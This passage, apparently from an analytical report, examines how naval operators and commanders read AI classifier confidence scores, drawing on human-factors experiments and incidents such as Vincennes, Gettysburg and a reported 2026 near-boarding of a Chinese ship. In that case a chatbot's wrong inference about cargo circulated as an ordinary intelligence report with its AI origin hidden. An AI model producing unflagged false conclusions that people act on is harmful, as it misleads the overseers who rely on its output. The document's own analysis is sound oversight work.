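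### Telling people how reliable an aid is

Bryant summarises combat identification experiments on a device for infantry. A unit on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes, the device can report only "unknown", because the target is not necessarily an enemy. Soldiers seem to struggle to decide how much to rely on the device.

How much an operator should rely on an "unknown" response depends partly on the share of enemies in the area. Suppose half of 100 people in an area are friends, half are enemies, and the friends' transponders work 90% of the time. Five friends and all 50 enemies stay silent, so 91% of the "unknown" responses come from enemies. In an area with 90 friends and 10 enemies, nine friends and all 10 enemies stay silent, and the figure is 53%, even though the transponders are just as reliable. A soldier who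 learned what "unknown" meant in the first area would shoot too readily in the second, and an officer who learned what AIS silence means at one reef could make the same mistake at another.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands found that participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability, and that telling them the true figure made both their trust and their reliance more appropriate. The more reliable they believed the aid was, the more they trusted it, and the more they trusted it, the more they relied on it. But their beliefs about its reliability were not closely linked to how much they relied on it. A crew member who learned the correct reliability figure in training may therefore still rely on the system too much or too little at sea.

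In a further experiment, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson put the reliability information on the aid's own display. People relied on the aid more appropriately when this information was part of the identification signal than when it appeared separately. This supports printing "M 21%" beside the trawler's symbol rather than giving the reliability only in a manual.

These were laboratory simulations of a soldier deciding whether to shoot, in which the same person saw the signal and acted on it. On a ship, the operator who sees the reliability information may not be the officer who decides.

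### Why a true probability may still change little

Officers may not simply act on the number they see, so correcting it may not be enough. Nizri and colleagues tested whether calibration changes how people use predictions, using their rain forecaster and a second model that predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. For rain, 30 people per version of the system judged 20 forecasts each and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. For loans, 35 people per version acted as bank officers and could revise their decision after seeing the prediction. In both tasks, calibrating the model made almost no difference to how closely people's decisions followed its predictions, and it did not change how much they said they trusted the model.

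A ship still needs calibration. The raw rain forecasts were off by about nine percentage points on average, which a person planning a picnic may not notice, but the trawler's raw score is 70 points too high in the area where militia boats are rare.

The researchers suspected that people distort even a correct probability. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, describes the distortion with a weighting function:

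w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability and w(p) is the weight that people give it. With γ = 0.71, a value that earlier researchers fitted to American survey answers, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Nizri and colleagues therefore ran the function backwards and displayed a figure that people would weigh correctly. For the probabilities in the trawler example, the exact calculation gives:

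| True probability | Weight people give it | Figure to display instead |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 26% | 15% |
| 78% | 66% | 89% |
| 95% | 86% | 99% |

When the researchers applied this adjustment to the calibrated model, decisions followed the predictions more closely in both tasks than with calibration alone.

Adjusting the displayed probability would be a bad idea on a warship, because the adjusted figure is no longer a probability and officers couldn't compare it with an action threshold or combine it with a second source. In the area where 60% of contacts are militia, the display would show 89% instead of 78%, and an officer looking at the 80% tick for naming would think the case was clear. Even if officers agreed with the model more often, they would not necessarily make better decisions. Marking the thresholds on the scale is a more honest solution, because the officer only has to see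 which side of a tick the mark is on.

High confidence scores can also mislead experts. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, diagnose breast ultrasound images with help from a system that was right 81% of the time. High confidence scores raised the clinicians' trust but also led them to over-rely on the system and diagnose less accurately. Low scores made them slower and less willing to agree with the system. All the clinicians used the types of support in the same order, so practice or fatigue may explain some of the differences between types. Still, they were professionals working in their own field, which makes them a better guide to naval operators than people judging rain forecasts.

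### Who follows wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on a task like a naval operator's. About 9,000 adults in nine countries used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds. In each, they gave an answer, received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In a control condition, they got no advice.

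People with a modest background in AI switched most often after advice from the AI. Their estimated rate was 25%, compared with 20% for those who knew least about AI and 16% for those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. If so, a one-hour briefing on AI might make a crew more likely to over-rely on a classifier. The 16% estimate is less certain because few people were at the top of the scale. Only 25 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

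The experiment measures switching better than it measures over-reliance. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so it was correct about half the time, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. Anyone who could do better than chance on their own had little reason to follow the advice, but the participants didn't know that.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture. Across all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the survey group in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after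 adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make under-reliance far more common than over-reliance. That figure is probably too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four in nine rounds included AI advice, so about 524 of the easier trials should have included advice. The analysis covers 516 trials, so it appears to include nearly all of these, even those in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. A cadet who gave the right answer and kept it after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected the advice. The finding on wrong advice does not have this problem, because switching from a right answer to a wrong one is a mistake under any method of counting.

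The cadets also switched more often when the instructions described extensive testing of the adviser (8.5% of the time) than when testing was still under way (4.6%). The public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust is better calibrated, and a navy would want its operators to respond this way. In this experiment, though, the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right, so paying attention to it did not help the cadets.

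The cadets were harder to mislead, but their training may not be the reason. They were volunteers from one course, they did much better than the public during practice (77% against 52%), and they took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common. The survey also took only 12 minutes, so it didn't give them weeks of experience with an aid that was nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more errors of over-reliance when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A classifier that has been right all month may therefore be most dangerous when it encounters a new kind of boat.

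### Sorting contacts without any help

A navy can't tell whether a classifier improves an operator's decisions without knowing how well the operator does alone. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, measured unaided performance on a simulated surveillance screen. The 35 participants, nearly all students, had 12 minutes per scenario to sort 30 contacts into friendly, uncertain and suspect. Each contact had seven features, such as whether its AIS was on, and a red square marked each suspicious feature. Contacts with up to two red squares were friendly, those with three or four were uncertain, and those with five or more were suspect. The features changed during the scenario, so participants had to keep checking them.

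Participants classified 80.8% of contacts correctly on average. When they were wrong, they tended to choose a less threatening label, calling suspect contacts uncertain and uncertain ones friendly. They found only 60% to 75% of the suspect contacts, depending on the scenario, but when they called a contact suspect they were right at least 90% of the time. Schulze and colleagues describe "uncertain" as the class that participants most often got wrong. Most errors did involve "uncertain", either as the true class or as the participant's answer, but in three of the four scenarios participants got a smaller share of the suspect contacts right than of the uncertain ones.

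Schulze and colleagues interpret this as caution about overstating a threat. Another possible explanation is that someone counting red squares in a hurry is more likely to overlook one than to imagine one, and each missed square makes the contact look safer. In contrast, the air traffic operators in Riveiro's experiment marked more targets suspect or hostile when they could see the uncertainty, but they were experienced and had a different task.

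The accuracy figure is also slightly inflated because the researchers excluded four people with unusually low scores, the kind of people a decision aid should help most.

In this task, a contact with four red squares is classed as "uncertain" by rule, and an operator can be completely sure that the label applies. The experiment therefore shows how well people count and remember under time pressure, but not how they handle a contact like the trawler, whose features they can read clearly without knowing whom the crew serves.

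The study was a baseline for a planned AI aid called Cognitive Shadow, which learns from people's decisions and then offers its own. A newer version also uses features of the situation to predict how reliable its advice will be, so that an operator would know when to ignore it. Nobody used the aid in this experiment, but the researchers plan to train it on the data they collected. A model that imitates these participants might smooth out their random slips but keep their tendency to miss suspect contacts. Training on the correct answers, which are available in a simulation, would avoid copying that tendency.

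### Whether people can learn to correct a system

Over time, an operator might learn to discount an overconfident classifier. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people in *Learning to Trust*. On each of 50 trials, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw the AI's choice of the most common colour and its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. After every trial, they were told whether their judgment was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

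People working with an overconfident AI judged correctly in 55% of the first ten trials and 87% of the last ten. They believed 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. They did equally well with an underconfident AI.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula:

ln(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c/(1 − c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence, v is the person's belief that the AI is right, b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the person responds to changes in its confidence. After each trial, b and w shift in proportion to the gap between what the person believed and what happened. The average participant began with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69, which turns a stated confidence of 91% into a belief of 90%, so participants initially took high confidence nearly at face value. Suppose the AI then turns out to be wrong and the person learns at a rate of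 0.1, a figure invented for this example. Then b falls to about 0.51 and w to about 0.48, and the next time the AI states 91%, the person's belief is only 84%.

Temperature scaling is the same formula with b fixed at 0 and w set to 1/T. For the hypothetical classifier, w would be 0.38. With enough feedback, an operator could in effect make the developer's correction mentally.

Many people failed to learn this when the AI's confidence was reversed, so that it was more often right when it expressed low confidence. In that condition, 44% of people still judged no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. Confidence can also be reversed at sea. Awais and colleagues found that a ship classifier tended to be more confident about a type of vessel missing from its training data than about the types it was trained on.

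The experiment was also much easier than a patrol. A perfect judge using only the AI's confidence could have told right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time, whereas the invented classifier's scores correctly separate militia from civilian boats only about 62% of the time. At sea, an operator may never find out what most contacts were, and those that are identified are often ones somebody chose to investigate, so they are not a representative sample.

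What operators learn about the score also depends on where they learned it. Someone trained on recordings in which half the boats are militia would learn to read 0.91 as about 70%, and would be badly wrong in an area where the correct reading is 21%. A software update can cause the opposite error. If developers start correcting the score without telling the crew, an operator used to discounting it will do so again and turn a correct 71% into 58%.

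### When the AI's confidence rubs off

Operators' confidence in their own judgement may also shift towards the system's. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict strangers' incomes in three rounds of 40, first alone, then with an AI that stated its confidence, then alone again. People's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's in the second round, and the shift persisted in the third. Feedback on whether each answer was right weakened the effect.

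A crew that treats the operator's opinion as a second source may count some of the classifier's evidence twice. Suppose the operator has seen the classifier's score of 0.91, looks at the trawler through binoculars and says "pretty sure she's militia". Part of that confidence may have come from the score.

### What explanations add

An explanation meant to help operators notice a system's errors may make them more confident without making them more accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel to find. People answered alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer, then was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence rose only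 after the explanation. The participants had also seen that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most would have done better by copying its answers.

The team then gave 100 people a harder set of puzzles, of which the AI got six out of ten right. People who saw a written explanation corrected 16% of the AI's errors, compared with 38% for people who saw its probability for each possible answer. The difference is large but not quite statistically significant, with 20 people in each group.

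Verbal logic questions gave the opposite result. People who saw written explanations from a language model got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer and 47.0% for those who saw its probabilities. They were the only group to beat the AI alone, which got 60% right, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

A person can check a verbal argument one step at a time, but a sentence about a shape gives them little to check. Identifying a vessel from a photograph is closer to the visual puzzles, so a fluent paragraph on why the trawler's hull resembles a militia boat's would probably only make an officer more confident. The list of evidence on the trawler's panel is more like the logic questions, because an officer can check an item such as "no nets in the water" with a camera.

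Cohen and colleagues also calculated afterwards how a simple rule would have done on the harder visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far apart and kept the person's answer otherwise. It would have got 69.5% right, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The rule had the benefit of hindsight, and it works only when a wide gap indicates a reliable answer.

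Conformal prediction sets encourage a similar division of labour. Operators are likely to accept a set that contains only "militia", but know that the decision is still open when it contains both "militia" and "civilian". Accepting single-label sets is dangerous because the 90% guarantee does not apply to them separately, and they can be wrong far more than 10% of the time. A crew that uses them therefore needs to know how often they are right, for militia and civilian boats separately.

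### Procedures, and the time they take

A ship can have its crew judge a contact before they see the classifier's output. The experiment on confidence supports this, since an opinion formed beforehand cannot have drifted towards the AI's. But it isn't clear that judging first leads to better decisions. Everyone in the aircraft experiments and Cohen's staged puzzles judged first, so none of these studies compared it with the alternative. Judging first may also make people stubborn. In the staged puzzles, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of accepting a conflicting answer from the AI by about 42%.

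Asking operators for a separate judgement before they see the classifier's takes time, which is short on a busy watch. In Schulze's task, 30 contacts that each changed twice in 12 minutes left about eight seconds per check, and a separate judgement every time would use up most of that. With a fast attack craft approaching, nobody should hide a warning to keep the operator's judgement independent. A slow trawler allows more time, but the proposed display prints "M 21%" beside the symbol, so the operator at the console has already seen the classifier's estimate. The easiest solution is to have a lookout with binoculars who has not seen the screen describe the boat while the operator works on other contacts, which adds almost no delay. However, if the lookout and the classifier both go by the shape of the hull, the same thing may mislead them both.

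Li and Steyvers got large improvements from 50 trials of training with feedback, which took about nine minutes. A crew could fit that into any day in port, using recordings of vessels whose identity is known. The recordings should show the corrected probability that the crew will see on patrol, match the local mix of vessels, and include some confident errors. If a tenth of the boats are militia, a 50-trial session contains about five of them, so the crew would need many sessions to learn much about them. They would also need new sessions after every software update. The experiment ended after the fiftieth trial, so it didn't measure how long the learning lasts.

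Crews can also learn how reliable the system is in each set of conditions. The combat identification experiments support this most directly, because people who knew the aid's true reliability relied on it more appropriately. A single overall figure can mislead. Suppose the invented classifier's 62 correct labels out of 100 came from 37 of 50 contacts in clear weather (74%) and 25 of 50 in haze (50%). An officer who knew only the 62% would rely on it too little in clear weather and too much in haze.

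This takes no time during a watch if the software picks the right figure for the range and weather and builds it into the probability. The number of identified vessels limits how finely the figures can be divided. With 50 contacts in each group, the 95% intervals run from 60% to 84% for clear weather and from 37% to 63% for haze, so they overlap slightly. Splitting the groups again by distance and type of camera would leave perhaps a dozen contacts in each. Where there are too few contacts, the software should show the crew "not tested in these conditions" instead of a percentage.

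## Passing the judgement up the chain of command

A commander who decides to shadow the invented trawler will usually report it to a headquarters, which may combine the report with others and brief a ministry. The people further up have not seen the photograph or the panel with the 21%, so they rely on what the people below them pass on, and uncertainty is the easiest part of a report to leave out.

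### How the doubt gets lost

A shared naval picture has one field for a contact's identity, and that field holds one value. If an operator enters "suspect" for the trawler, every ship's display shows the same red symbol whether the operator's estimate was 21% or 78%. Entering "unknown" also hides the estimate. The operator can keep the trawler at "unknown" and send the probability in a separate message that quotes the track number, but someone on the other ship then has to read that message.

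Spoken summaries lose the doubt in a different way. A watch officer with two minutes to brief 30 contacts has four seconds for each, so "unlikely to be militia, low confidence, check for nets" becomes "possible militia trawler". This can happen even when everyone is careful. A report might pass from the operator to the warfare officer, the commander, a headquarters and a ministry. If the caveat survives each of those four hand-offs 80% of the time, it reaches the ministry only 41% of the time.

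A missed note from an intelligence analyst may have contributed to an American missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in late February 2026, during the US war with Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found two central failures. The military missed the analyst's note that the building was a school, and its systems did not exchange information. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the strike reportedly killed at least 175 people, including about 120 children. The office adds that the military reportedly completed its investigation in April but that neither Congress nor the public had received it, so the account of the missed note still depends on press reporting.

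Repetition has the opposite effect, adding confidence without new evidence. Suppose the patrol ship reports the trawler as probable militia, an aircraft repeats the label from the shared picture, and a coast guard station includes it in a daily summary. The headquarters now has three reports, all based on one classifier score. If its analysts treat them as independent, each with the classifier's likelihood ratio of 2.33, the probability that the trawler is militia rises from 21% to 59% in the area with 10% militia. Five such reports would raise it to 88%, past the 80% needed to name the vessel publicly.

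Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. The usual defence is to give each observation its own reference number and to make everyone who repeats it quote that number. An analyst can then see that five reports all come from one photograph.

### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The intelligence report described the ship as carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

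The report began with an analyst at a special operations command who had intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the analyst asked an AI chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as "formatted like any other". Commanders treated it as accurate and began preparing to stop the ship.

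Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of those two and a third source said aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely, found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which reprints a passage of CNN's text, quotes one source calling the report "entirely false" and saying it "almost started a war". The ship sailed on, and CNN could not find out what it was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

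The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story, and it did not answer CNN's request for comment. An official later told a Spanish news agency that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats every day and remains committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence, but declined to discuss specific reports (Europa Press, *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026). The same article noted that Beijing had not commented by 19 September. The next day, a Chinese state newspaper published the views of two analysts in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026). Shen Yi of Fudan University called for the two countries to set up ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises, and said they could do so without sharing algorithms or military data. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company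 SenseTime, recommended the long-standing practice of checking information against several sources.

CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before. They said each military organisation adopts its own AI tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking what the tools produce. The Maritime Executive describes a narrower gap, a lack of joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when choosing targets. The Pentagon's general principles require its AI to be traceable, reliable and governable. Traceability should let a reader find out which sentences came from a chatbot, but in this case officials seem to have learned that only by examining the report piece by piece.

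The story reached Congress within days. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they wanted the watchdogs to examine the boarding and the Minab strike, and to look for other serious failures not yet public. They also criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 directive on the use of AI in national security. Their letter sets no rule, and because it relies on press accounts, it does not confirm either incident.

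The senators wrote that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No intelligence service could meet that standard, since even reports written entirely by people contain errors. A standard requiring analysts to trace every important claim to its source before anyone acted on it would be easier to enforce.

Details of the episode also changed as other outlets retold it. CNN reported that officials found the error, but The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations command analyst found it. That article also attributes the aircraft to "the two other sources", which turns three overlapping witnesses into four separate ones. The subheading of TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* says the military nearly attacked the ship,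 whereas CNN reported that it was preparing to intercept and board. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, is faithful and short. None of these articles adds a witness to what happened to the ship, so that account still rests only on CNN's four anonymous sources.

### What carries over to a vessel classifier

A language model made the error, which was about cargo. A ship classifier can't falsely report a nuclear shipment, because it can only choose among the classes its developers gave it. Someone can also test its scores against identified vessels, whereas nobody seems to have known how often the chatbot was right about manifests. The episode therefore doesn't show how often a classifier will mislabel a trawler, and four anonymous accounts of one near miss aren't enough to estimate an error rate for chatbots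 either.

The chatbot's inference passed from the analyst to the boarding team in a format that readers associated with trained analysts, and apparently nothing on the page showed that a chatbot had produced it. A classifier's label can gain authority in the same way when an operator types "militia trawler" into a standard contact report, especially if a language model tidies the wording.

The report may also have looked better supported than it was. A reader who saw both open-source information and signals intelligence might have assumed that they agreed about the cargo. But if neither mentioned nuclear components and only the chatbot's reasoning connected them, the chatbot was the only source for the conclusion.

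The claim was also very unlikely to begin with. Suppose, using invented figures, that one cargo ship in 10,000 in those waters carried parts for a nuclear weapon, and that the chatbot would flag every such ship and one in 100 of the others. A flagged ship would then have about a 1% chance of carrying the parts. That is enough reason to follow the ship and reread the manifest, but a poor reason to put armed sailors aboard. A cargo ship can't outrun a warship, so there was probably time to check before the aircraft took off.

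### USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare the crew's recollections with tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system.

| | What the system recorded | What the crew reported |
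|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing from take-off, and at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Descending towards the ship |
| Transponder | A civilian code only | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters as well |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |

The two accounts differed early on about the transponder, the radio set with which an aircraft answers queries. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, which served both civilian and military aircraft. An operator on the cruiser reported a brief reply in the military code. The investigators thought he had probably left his equipment pointed at the airfield while the Airbus flew on, and so picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Within minutes, crew members on the ship's internal voice circuits had turned this uncertain reply into a report of an "F-14".

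Once the crew had that label, they interpreted later data in light of it. The investigators found that one petty officer kept calling out that the aircraft was descending while his own console showed it climbing. They called this "scenario fulfillment", an unconscious effort to fit the evidence to a story already in mind. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude, so he depended on what people told him. When an officer told him that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, he raised a hand to acknowledge the warning, but it had no further effect.

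Kahn and colleagues credit the combat system with correctly identifying the airliner, but the investigation does not go that far. The system recorded a height, a speed and a transponder code that together fitted an airliner, but it also held the ship's own label for the track, which had started as "unknown, assumed enemy" because the aircraft came from Iran.

The *Vincennes* told the joint task force headquarters that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that the ship intended to fire if the aircraft came within 20 miles, and asked whether the headquarters agreed. The headquarters agreed, provided the ship gave a warning first. It had only the cruiser's label to go on, so its agreement was not an independent check. If the message had read "unknown aircraft from Bandar Abbas, one doubtful military reply, civilian code, height not checked", somebody there might have asked for the height. Nobody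 asked the captain of the frigate *Sides*, whose ship was tracking the same aircraft and who had already judged that it was not a threat.

Later analysts have offered an explanation for the reports of a descent. When the cruiser and the *Sides* matched their tracks, the system changed the airliner's track number, and the old number went to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who called up the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's height. Whether or not this happened, the possibility is a good reason for a message to give a contact's position and time as well as its number.

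### What the message should carry

A report about an uncertain contact needs enough in it for a reader two levels up to judge the claim without phoning the ship. The invented trawler's operator could send this, in the area where 10% of contacts are militia:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | Message 1 on track 0417, with position |
| Observed | Steel trawler, about 50 metres, loitering near the reef. No AIS received. Name not read |
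| Claim | The vessel is maritime militia |
| Probability | Unlikely, 21% (range 9 to 40%). Confidence low: only 20 test vessels had similar scores |
| Basis | One photograph, one classifier. Likelihood ratio 2.33, assumed local share of militia 10% |
| Time | Photograph 06:02. Sent 06:10. Lapses 12:10 unless renewed |
| AI involvement | Software classified the photograph and calculated the probability. The operator wrote the rest and has not judged the hull separately |
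| Would change it | Nets in the water: 4%. Good view, no nets: 37%. A readable name: reassess |
| Not determined | Intent |
| Can withdraw | Principal Warfare Officer |

The probability has its own row because readers would otherwise take the claim as a finding. Quoting the likelihood ratio and the local militia share separately also lets a headquarters correct the probability. If its analysts have better information and put the militia share near that reef at 30%, the odds become (3/7) × 2.33 = 1, a probability of 50%.

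The lapse time matters because a label can stay on the screen after the evidence for it is out of date. At 12:10 the track returns to "unknown" on everyone's display unless somebody on the ship has looked again. The six-hour limit is arbitrary, and a busy strait would need a shorter one.

A bare "AI-assisted" stamp would be much less useful than the row on AI involvement. If officials succeed in bringing AI into nearly every part of their work, nearly every report will carry the stamp, and readers will stop noticing it. The stamp also fails to separate harmless uses from dangerous ones. In the Chinese ship episode, the analyst used AI to infer the cargo and then to lay out the report, and only the inference was dangerous. Readers needed to know that a chatbot had supplied it, and whether anyone had compared it with the manifest.

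Some officers will discount any estimate marked as machine-assisted, even a good one. A line on how the system performed on identified vessels would help them more than a general warning, and the "Confidence low" entry is already a start on that line. Dropping the marking to protect the classifier's reputation would be a mistake, because a reader who later learns that a machine was involved will discount every earlier report as well.

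### A second source

Before a severe action such as public naming or firing to disable, the chain of command should require evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier. A person's judgement that the hull looks like a militia boat's does not meet this requirement if they had already seen the 21%. Neither does a headquarters' agreement based only on the ship's own message.

A rule that only requires two sources would still be too crude, because sources differ so much in strength. In the area with 10% militia, a second source needs a likelihood ratio of about 15 to raise the trawler from 21% to the 80% needed for naming. The drone that finds no nets has a ratio of 2.25, so the ship could truthfully report that two independent sources agree and still have only a 37% chance of being right. A hull number that matches a well-documented militia boat, read by someone with a clear view, might reach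 15. Where 60% of contacts are militia, the trawler is already at 78%, and even the drone's weak evidence would take it past the threshold.

The rule should therefore require a second source to bring the combined probability above the threshold, and someone other than the original analyst should calculate that probability. That person should also check the original photograph or document. In the Chinese ship episode, a closer look at the report was enough to expose the error, and someone could have taken that look before anyone briefed a boarding team.

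Self-defence has to be an exception, because a crew that sees a missile launch can't wait for a second ship to confirm it. The exception should depend on the threat a contact poses, not on how it has been labelled. A trawler that turns to ram the patrol ship may justify force whoever employs its crew, but an old message calling a trawler militia does not justify force against it while it sits still.

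### Withdrawing a label

In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, citing the Navy's investigation, reports that the cruiser fired at two Super Hornets between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., hitting one and missing the other by one or two plane lengths. It also targeted a third but did not fire on it.

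The first clear sign of the mistake outside the cruiser came when a legal officer in the carrier strike group noticed the blue symbols of friendly aircraft on a contact that others were treating as a missile. Soon afterwards a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, word of possible friendly fire then spread, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had already launched both missiles by 11:26, so the delay did not cause the loss, but it left the ship without an order to stop firing while more friendly aircraft were in the air.

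Many people knew, but the person with the authority to give the order did not give it. A label on a contact needs one named person who can withdraw it, known to everyone on the watch. On the fictional patrol ship, this could be the Principal Warfare Officer, with a duty officer ashore responsible for any copy that has left the ship. Anyone, of any rank, should be able to challenge the label, as the legal officer and the officer on the *Vincennes* in effect did. A challenge should immediately return the contact to "unknown", and it should stay that way unless the named officer restores the old label.

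Making withdrawal easy is risky because a militia crew that knew about the rule could trail a net for ten minutes to get itself relabelled. Returning the contact to "unknown" rather than "neutral" limits the damage, since the "unknown" label gives a ship no reason to stop watching.

The correction also has to reach everyone who had the first version. Suppose the ship sends its message to three headquarters and each forwards it to four others. Fifteen offices now have the claim, but a correction sent to the original addressees reaches three. Each office therefore has to keep a list of where it sent the message. If the drone finds nets, the follow-up on the invented trawler could read:

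> Message 2 on track 0417 replaces message 1. At 06:50 a drone camera saw nets in the water behind the trawler. The chance that it is militia is now about 4%. If you marked the track suspect, return it to unknown. Send this to everyone you sent message 1 to, and acknowledge.

At 4% the ship can also leave the trawler alone. Halting an operation does not replace a message correcting the original report. After the boarding was called off, any office that still held the original report on the Chinese ship would have had a well-formatted document about nuclear components, which an analyst could have found in a search a year later.

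### What it costs in time

If an officer needed two minutes to check a message of this kind, checking one for each of a patrol ship's 200 contacts would take nearly seven hours. The ship should therefore send the full message only when someone proposes to change a label or act on it. Software can fill in most of the fields, because the probability, its range, the time of the photograph and the number of test vessels are already in the system. The operator has to write what is visible and whether anybody has checked it.

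A crew tracking a slow trawler can usually spend ten minutes preparing and checking a message. The captain of the *Vincennes* had less than four minutes between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire, which was too short for a ten-row form. A spoken version could have given the claim, the doubt and one fact that would settle it: "Possible F-14, one doubtful reply. Check height." Reading the height off a console takes a few seconds. Time pressure doesn't explain why people kept reporting a descent that their consoles did not show.

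Checks can also run while the ship gets ready, so it may sometimes be right to launch aircraft before the checks on a report are complete. The danger is that once an operation has been prepared, stopping it takes more evidence than starting it did. Requiring a named officer to confirm, at a fixed point before boarding, that someone has read the source material would put the burden of proof back on those who want to proceed. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship appear to have made their checks very late, with no common rule requiring them.

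### Naming a vessel in public

Within the chain of command, a second message can replace the first. But once a government has told the press that a trawler is militia, newspapers, other governments and the crew's own country will have copies of the claim, and they won't be on any list for receiving corrections.

Hours after the United States shot down Flight 655, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told reporters that the aircraft had been outside the commercial air corridor, descending, and flying at about 450 knots. He was passing on what the ship's crew had reported. The tapes showed that the airliner was inside the corridor, climbing, and flying at about 380 knots, and the Pentagon published those findings in August, more than six weeks later. By then many people had reason to believe that the first account was a lie, although it seems to have begun as an honest mistake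 on the ship.

A navy could have reduced the damage by releasing only what it had checked, and the same approach would work for the trawler. A spokesman could publish a video and say that a 50-metre steel trawler with no AIS signal had spent nine hours near the reef and had not answered the coast guard's request to identify itself. That statement would remain true even if the crew turned out to be fishing. The spokesman could add "militia" the following week, with the hull number and the Chinese source that lists it.

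Officials who want to expose the militia will object that such a statement is weak and that Beijing relies on this reticence for its deniability. They are right that the tactic works if a government never names a vessel. But it is much easier to prove that China runs a militia than that any one boat belongs to it. A government can make the general accusation on the evidence of hundreds of vessels and years of records, and wait to call a particular trawler a militia vessel until someone other than the first analyst has checked the evidence and signed the release.

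## Testing whether the message gets through

A navy could adopt the corrected probability, the panel and the ten-row message without knowing whether they give a commander an accurate idea of the invented trawler. The classifier may do badly in winter, the commander may take "unlikely" to mean 5%, the watch may decide no better than it did without the software, or a headquarters may receive only the word "militia". Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next, so each needs its own test. The 95% in the table is an illustrative pass mark.

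| Layer | Passes if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
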